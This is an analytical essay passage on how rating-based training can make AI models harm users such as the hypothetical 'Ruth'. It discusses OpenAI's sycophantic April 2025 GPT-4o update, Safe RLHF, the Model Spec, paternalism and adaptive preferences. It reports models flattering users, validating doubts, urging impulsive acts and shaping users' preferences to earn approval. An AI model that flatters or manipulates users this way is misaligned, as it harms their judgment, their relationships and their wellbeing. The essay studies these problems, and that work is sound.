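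The recent projects also have gaps. DeVos and colleagues invited every man who filled in their form and still ended up with half as many men as women, and nobody who volunteered was very conservative. The STELA groups required fluent English. A support group for people harmed by chatbots mostly attracts those who have realised what happened, or whose families have, so it will seldom hear from someone who still believes what the chatbot told them. People like Ruth are also easy to miss. If she read about spirals, she might decide that she had no problem because nothing so dramatic was happening to her.

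Including more people does not automatically help. Moats and Ganguly warn that small groups stay marginal in large representative exercises, where larger groups can outvote them. Separate groups for people who use an assistant in particular ways would avoid this, because one group's category would not need majority support outside that group.

The developer also has an obvious interest in a definition of the harm that rarely applies to its product. Participants would have some protection if they could publish their own version, see what the developer changed and object to it. Moats and Ganguly go further, suggesting that communities could own the data and train models for their own use. One of OpenAI's ten teams worked with African artists on an image generator that would trace each picture back to the artists whose work it drew on, so that those artists could be credited or paid. It is harder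 to see how this would work for a general assistant with hundreds of millions of users, but a group that supplied the episodes could at least decide who else may read them.

Some people will not want the name. Clanchy argues that people can have an interest in keeping parts of their lives unintelligible to others, and in not being sorted into social kinds meant to explain much about them. Ruth might be glad to learn that other people rehearse arguments too, but still object to a company storing the word "rehearser" with her account. A developer can test the category on volunteers' conversations and use it to compare versions of the assistant without linking it to any named person.

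## Deciding what to train and release when ratings and other evidence conflict

A group may need months to agree on a name for a harm and test it, while developers update their assistants every few weeks. Developers therefore sometimes have to decide whether to release an update that has good ratings but makes someone vaguely uneasy. OpenAI faced that choice in April 2025 and relied on the ratings.

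### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT. The April update combined several changes, including the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. The update's standard test results looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it, but nothing in the release process measured sycophancy.

OpenAI also has expert testers talk to each new model before launch. Some worried about this one's tone and style, and some reported that it "felt" slightly off. The testers knew about sycophancy, since OpenAI had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o for a while, but they did not recognize it in this model and none of them flagged it explicitly.

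OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had noticed a problem. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI now believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

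The company later promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, let volunteers try some models early, and treat personality problems as a possible reason to block a release. It also committed to blocking launches based on "qualitative signals", such as testers' impressions, even when trials with users look good.

### What OpenAI has done since

In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it. The version was meant to improve the length of responses, but automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. OpenAI did not explain in its *Model Release Notes* what the flags were about. It evidently acted because of the increase, perhaps without having a full explanation for it.

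Later models flatter people less, according to OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5, reported in *Egy korszak véget ér*, an October 2026 article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus. Sycophantic answers in targeted tests fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. In early measurements of real use, excessive agreement fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. OpenAI promised more tests of models' emotional impact in its essay *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, and introduced benchmarks for emotional reliance in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). With help from more than 170 mental health experts, the company also reduced poor responses to people in distress by 65–80%.

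All this work concerns harms that already have names. It might do little for Ruth, who is not in a crisis and whose assistant gives her sensible answers. It is also hard to know whether OpenAI has kept its promise about testers' impressions, since release notes would not normally mention a model that a company held back because somebody felt uneasy.

### Complaints that give no reason

A developer could add a button labelled "Something is wrong" that asks for no explanation and covers the past few weeks instead of one answer. A user who suspects the conversations are harming them, but cannot explain why, could use it. These reports should not be used directly to train a reward model, because they don't identify which answers were at fault. The developer could count the reports for each version of the assistant and invite some of the people who sent them to an interview.

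If Ruth blames the winter, she would never press that button. One labelled "I've been feeling worse lately" would suit her better, but people would also press it because they had flu or could not pay the rent, so it would be useful only for comparing versions. Either button might get little use, since participants in the trial of warm and cold assistants used theirs only to report technical problems.

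### Keeping harm out of the total

An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score, so enough pleasure can make up for any amount of harm. Developers can instead fit two models, one that predicts how much people will like an answer and another that predicts how much harm it will do. Dai and colleagues did this in *Safe RLHF* (2023). They asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score below a limit. Training increased the penalty for harm when the average was above the limit and reduced it when the average was below.

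Whether this helps Ruth depends on where the harm scores come from. If a form asks her each night whether the answer harmed her, she will say no thirty times, and the harm model will learn that taking her side is safe. The developer would then have two misleading scores, and the harm score would be especially reassuring. A harm model trained on the results of a randomised trial would learn from the answers' actual effects. Even then, a limit on *average* harm can allow severe harm to a few people as long as most answers do none.

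### Scores that allow for doubt

Another approach is to train several reward models on the same data and lower an answer's score when they disagree about it. This discourages strange answers that the models have no good basis for scoring. But, like a range of scores, it misses a harm that none of the raters connect with the answer. In Ruth's case, the reason to doubt the scores has to come from outside the ratings, such as from a worried tester or an early trial.

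In the earlier example, answer A took Ruth's side, which gave her 2 units of pleasure and cost her 3 units of tension the next day. Answer B suggested letting the quarrel drop and was worth 1. If the developer is unsure about the tension and gives it a probability q, then on average A is worth:

2 − 3q

B is the better answer whenever q is more than one third, so the developer can act on a harm it has not proved and Ruth has not noticed. If the possible harm were 30 units instead of 3, a probability of just over 3% would be enough.

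A more cautious developer might judge each answer by its worst outcome. A could be worth −1, so the developer would choose B however unlikely the harm was. But B may have hidden harms too. Suppose that in one quarrel out of ten, Ruth's partner is treating her badly, and advice to let it drop leaves her 10 units worse off. B is now worth 0 on average, so A is better unless q is more than two thirds. B's worst outcome is now −9, so the cautious developer would choose A. The cautious choice depends on which harms somebody has thought of, and developers will probably think first of the ones in the news.

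### Limits and written principles

Some rules exclude a kind of behaviour no matter how highly users rate it. OpenAI publishes rules for its models' behaviour in the Model Spec. Users can override some of them, such as the default tone, but not others. In October 2025, OpenAI added a rule that users cannot override, called "Respect real-world ties". It forbids the assistant from forming a relationship with a user that undermines their "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions" (OpenAI, 2025).

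In one of the Spec's examples, a user wants to stop talking to all their friends because they never understand. A good reply asks whether the user has told the friends how they feel, while a bad one agrees that people let you down and suggests relying on the assistant instead. When another user asks whether to break up with someone, the assistant should help them work out what has changed without deciding for them. The assistant may politely push back when a request seems to go against the user's best interests, but should respect the user's final decision. The Spec also bars the assistant from pursuing revenue for OpenAI, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that the company does not intend to optimise for "non-beneficial time-on-site".

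Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. Relying on Claude is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friend does them good, not because they feel compelled to. The constitution also treats paternalism and moralising as disrespectful.

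Ruth's conversations would probably satisfy OpenAI's rule. The answers are kind and practical, and they encourage her to talk to her partner. Her trouble comes from having the same conversation every night, and OpenAI points out that an assistant can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction. A model with a memory of earlier evenings could detect the repetition, but it would have no reason to respond differently without a principle about repetition. Such a principle might conflict with another rule in the Spec, which forbids the assistant from steering users towards an agenda of its own.

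Anthropic's test of endorsement on reflection fits Ruth better because it covers her reliance on the assistant as well as the quality of each answer. But applying the test requires knowing what she would endorse on reflection, and her thirty approvals don't contain that information.

Written principles also take time to affect what a model does. OpenAI describes the Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of its models, and in March 2026 it published a set of tests to measure how closely the models follow it. OpenAI added principles for users under 18 in December 2025 and clarified its guidance on relationships with teenagers in August 2026. In October 2026, the campaign group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens and called it an unacceptable risk. The product failed in five key areas, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic,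 2026).

### Holding back a release

In hindsight, OpenAI should have listened to its testers. Whether developers should always listen to them depends on how often testers are uneasy about models that turn out to be fine, and OpenAI has not published that figure.

Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 70% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they will be uneasy about 7 faulty ones and 18 sound ones, so 72% of the updates that make them uneasy will be sound. It would still be right to listen to them if releasing a faulty update does more than about 2.6 times as much damage as delaying a sound one. The delay could be short. An interviewer could ask the testers to reread the replies that bothered them, and a colleague could turn their descriptions into a test. OpenAI's testers might have refined their complaint from "tone"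 to "flattery" within a day or two.

Testers would notice Ruth's problem only if they used the assistant the way she does. A tester who tries fifty different requests in a day will ask about the quarrel once and get a good answer.

Developers may prefer to release a model and withdraw it if something goes wrong, but withdrawal becomes harder once people are attached to the model. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days in April 2025 and restored the earlier version. When it tried to retire that version on releasing GPT-5 in August, users were furious and the company reversed its decision, as the forum post *AI craziness mitigation efforts* recounts. GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026.

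### Reasons to leave the decision to users

Many of the people who wanted GPT-4o back would have said that OpenAI had no business deciding what was good for them. Such decisions are usually called paternalism, which means interfering with someone's choices for their own good without their consent. Ruth is an adult, and nobody would stop her from phoning a friend who always took her side. A developer that makes the assistant less sympathetic does not forbid her anything, but if it makes the change without telling her, she has no chance to object or look for another assistant.

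Sharma and colleagues share this worry, even though they are studying how assistants harm people's judgment. They believe that people have to discover their own values, so an AI system that substitutes its own value judgments can disempower someone even when it is meant to help. In their example, a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest might believe that the land is degraded scrubland when it is home to endangered species. An assistant can correct that mistake without disrespect, but pressing the person to rank the forest above the local economy, or the other way round, would substitute its values for theirs.

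For a similar reason, OpenAI does not want its models to decide which instructions to obey by judging what is good for society. If it trained them to do that, the company would in effect be settling moral questions for everyone.

Developers also make mistakes. A trial might show that an assistant that takes people's side adds 2 points of tension on average, but developers can infer very little about Ruth from that average. If her partner is a bully, which he may be, an assistant that helps her see what is unfair may be doing her a great deal of good even if it adds tension.

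The company's own interests can also influence the decision. Users can't easily check a claim about their long-term wellbeing, so a developer could use one to justify removing a feature that costs too much to run, or avoiding subjects that lead to lawsuits. One of the three goals at the start of the Model Spec is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. That is a normal goal for a company, and OpenAI is open about it, but it means a cautious change is not necessarily for Ruth's benefit. A company that earns money from heavy use also has a reason to conclude that heavy use is healthy.

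### Reasons to look beyond what users prefer

These arguments give good grounds for distrusting a developer's judgment, but a developer that follows the ratings is still using its judgment. Somebody at OpenAI decided to reward thumbs-up clicks and chose how much weight to give them. A developer also makes a decision about Ruth's welfare when it trains on the rating she gives at eleven at night and never asks about the next morning.

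The charge of paternalism also depends on Ruth being the only person affected. Her partner has to live with the quarrels too, and he can't rate the responses. If flattery makes users less willing to apologise, as the experiments on disputes suggest it may, reducing flattery would also protect the other person in the dispute.

Preferences can also reflect what people have had to put up with. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster begins with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster calls such preferences adaptive because they adjust to what is available, without the person intending or noticing it. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were malnourished and had no reliable water supply, yet apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged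 them to discuss their situation. A satisfaction survey before the programme would have missed the problem. Nussbaum would judge their lives against a list of things that everyone should be able to do or be, such as being in good health.

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader argues that outsiders are too quick to assume that such people have lost the ability to choose. A woman who eats last in her household, for example, may be accepting the best arrangement available to her. Khader thinks a preference deserves suspicion if it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, formed under bad conditions, and would probably change under better ones. Even then, she wants outsiders to work with the person to decide what to do.

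Ruth is a weak example of an adaptive preference. A better one is someone who confides in an assistant because nobody else has ever listened, since they might well prefer a friend if they had one. These philosophers were mostly writing about severe deprivation, and a developer that applied the idea to one tense month could dismiss almost any preference as adaptive. Khader's version is safer to borrow because it gives the developer a reason to talk to Ruth without justifying ignoring her.

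### When the assistant has changed the preference

An assistant can also create the preferences it satisfies. Carroll, Foote and colleagues examine this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Standard training methods treat preferences as fixed, so they can reward a system for making users easier to please.

Suppose Ruth at first gets 1 unit of enjoyment from a month of sympathy and 2 from a month of suggestions to let things drop. A month of sympathy changes her tastes, and she then gets 4 units from each further month of it. A month of suggestions to let things drop leaves her tastes as they were. The developer has to choose one of the two for both of the next two months, and the better choice depends on which of her tastes count.

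| Tastes that count | Two months of sympathy | Two months of letting it drop | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those she has at the time | 1 + 4 = 5 | 2 + 2 = 4 | Sympathy |
| Those she had at the start | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | Letting it drop |
| Those she ends up with | 4 + 4 = 8 | 2 + 2 = 4 | Sympathy |

Ordinary ratings follow the top row, and they favour sympathy only because it changed her tastes. Going by her original tastes avoids this problem, but the same rule would count against a teacher who gets a bored pupil to love mathematics. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which tastes should count and find that each either permits influence people would not want or is too risk-averse. They suspect no simple solution exists.

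The shift in this example is invented, but the month-long ChatGPT study found signs of something like it.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues go further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), arguing that preferences are the wrong target for alignment. A record of choices leaves out the reasons and values behind them, and people may hold values they cannot weigh on a single scale. They propose that an assistant should meet standards suited to its role, which the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. People already judge doctors this way, by more than whether their patients leave happy. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, likewise treats preferences as evidence about what an AI system should do, not as the final standard.

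A standard for relationship advice might include pointing out when someone returns to the same quarrel for the tenth time. Ruth could agree that this is a good rule for an adviser and still be annoyed by it tonight. The proposal's weak point is the negotiation. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked over 1,000 people how its models should behave, found that they largely agreed with the Spec, and adopted some changes where they did not. This was real consultation, but OpenAI decided which changes to adopt, and people in a survey can ask for protection only from harms that they or the question writers have thought of.

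### Telling Ruth and asking again

The developer could tell Ruth what it has found and ask what she wants, rather than choosing between her ratings and its own opinion. It might explain that, in a trial, people who kept discussing the same quarrel with a sympathetic assistant were slightly tenser a month later, though this may not be true of her. It could then offer to have the assistant point out when she returns to an old quarrel. If she declines, her refusal should carry more weight than a thumbs-up, because she has considered the possible harm.

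This has two problems. The message could make Ruth tense, just as the film about wind turbines gave people symptoms. And if the assistant has already changed her tastes, her answer will reflect that change. The developer could also ask new users. If most of them want the reminder and most long-term users don't, habit may be the reason, though long-term users may have learned that they don't need it.

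A break of a few weeks would provide another clue. Elster observed that what people learn from experience tends to last when their circumstances change back, while an adaptive preference tends to reverse. If Ruth stopped wanting the nightly conversations after three weeks without them, habit would probably explain much of her taste for them. That wouldn't make the taste harmful, since plenty of people would also lose interest in coffee after a few weeks without it.

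### Choosing changes that people can undo

The Model Spec tells assistants that act on a user's behalf to favour steps that are easy to reverse, such as archiving emails instead of deleting them. Developers could apply the same rule to their own decisions. Adding a reminder that Ruth can switch off is easy to reverse, but retraining the assistant to be less sympathetic to everybody is not. Even if the company keeps the old model, some users will have left and others won't know what they are missing.

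How much evidence the developer needs also depends on how reversible the *harm* is. The developer should act on much weaker evidence of a broken marriage or a suicide attempt, which have lasting consequences, than of a tense month, which usually passes. For Ruth, a suspicion and a small average effect would justify offering the reminder and running a larger trial, but not changing the assistant for everyone without telling users.

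### A right to reject the diagnosis

Ruth can contest the developer's view of her only if she knows about it, so the assistant should tell her why it is pointing out a pattern and let her say that it is mistaken. She might explain that she and her partner now quarrel less, or that he frightens her and she has nobody else to tell. The developer would learn something from either reply that was not in any rating. The developer must not treat her disagreement as another symptom, because then no user could ever prove the developer wrong.

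Switching off a reminder protects only the user who does it. Users who think the principle behind the reminder is wrong need a way to challenge it on everyone's behalf, preferably one reviewed by people who do not work for the developer.

This right needs a limit, because a user convinced that his neighbours are spying on him will also reject the diagnosis. An assistant can decline to confirm a baseless suspicion however strongly he objects, since whether the neighbours are spying does not depend on his values. But Ruth's values matter a great deal to whether she should spend her evenings going over a quarrel, so once she knows what the trial found, the decision should be hers unless someone else is in danger.
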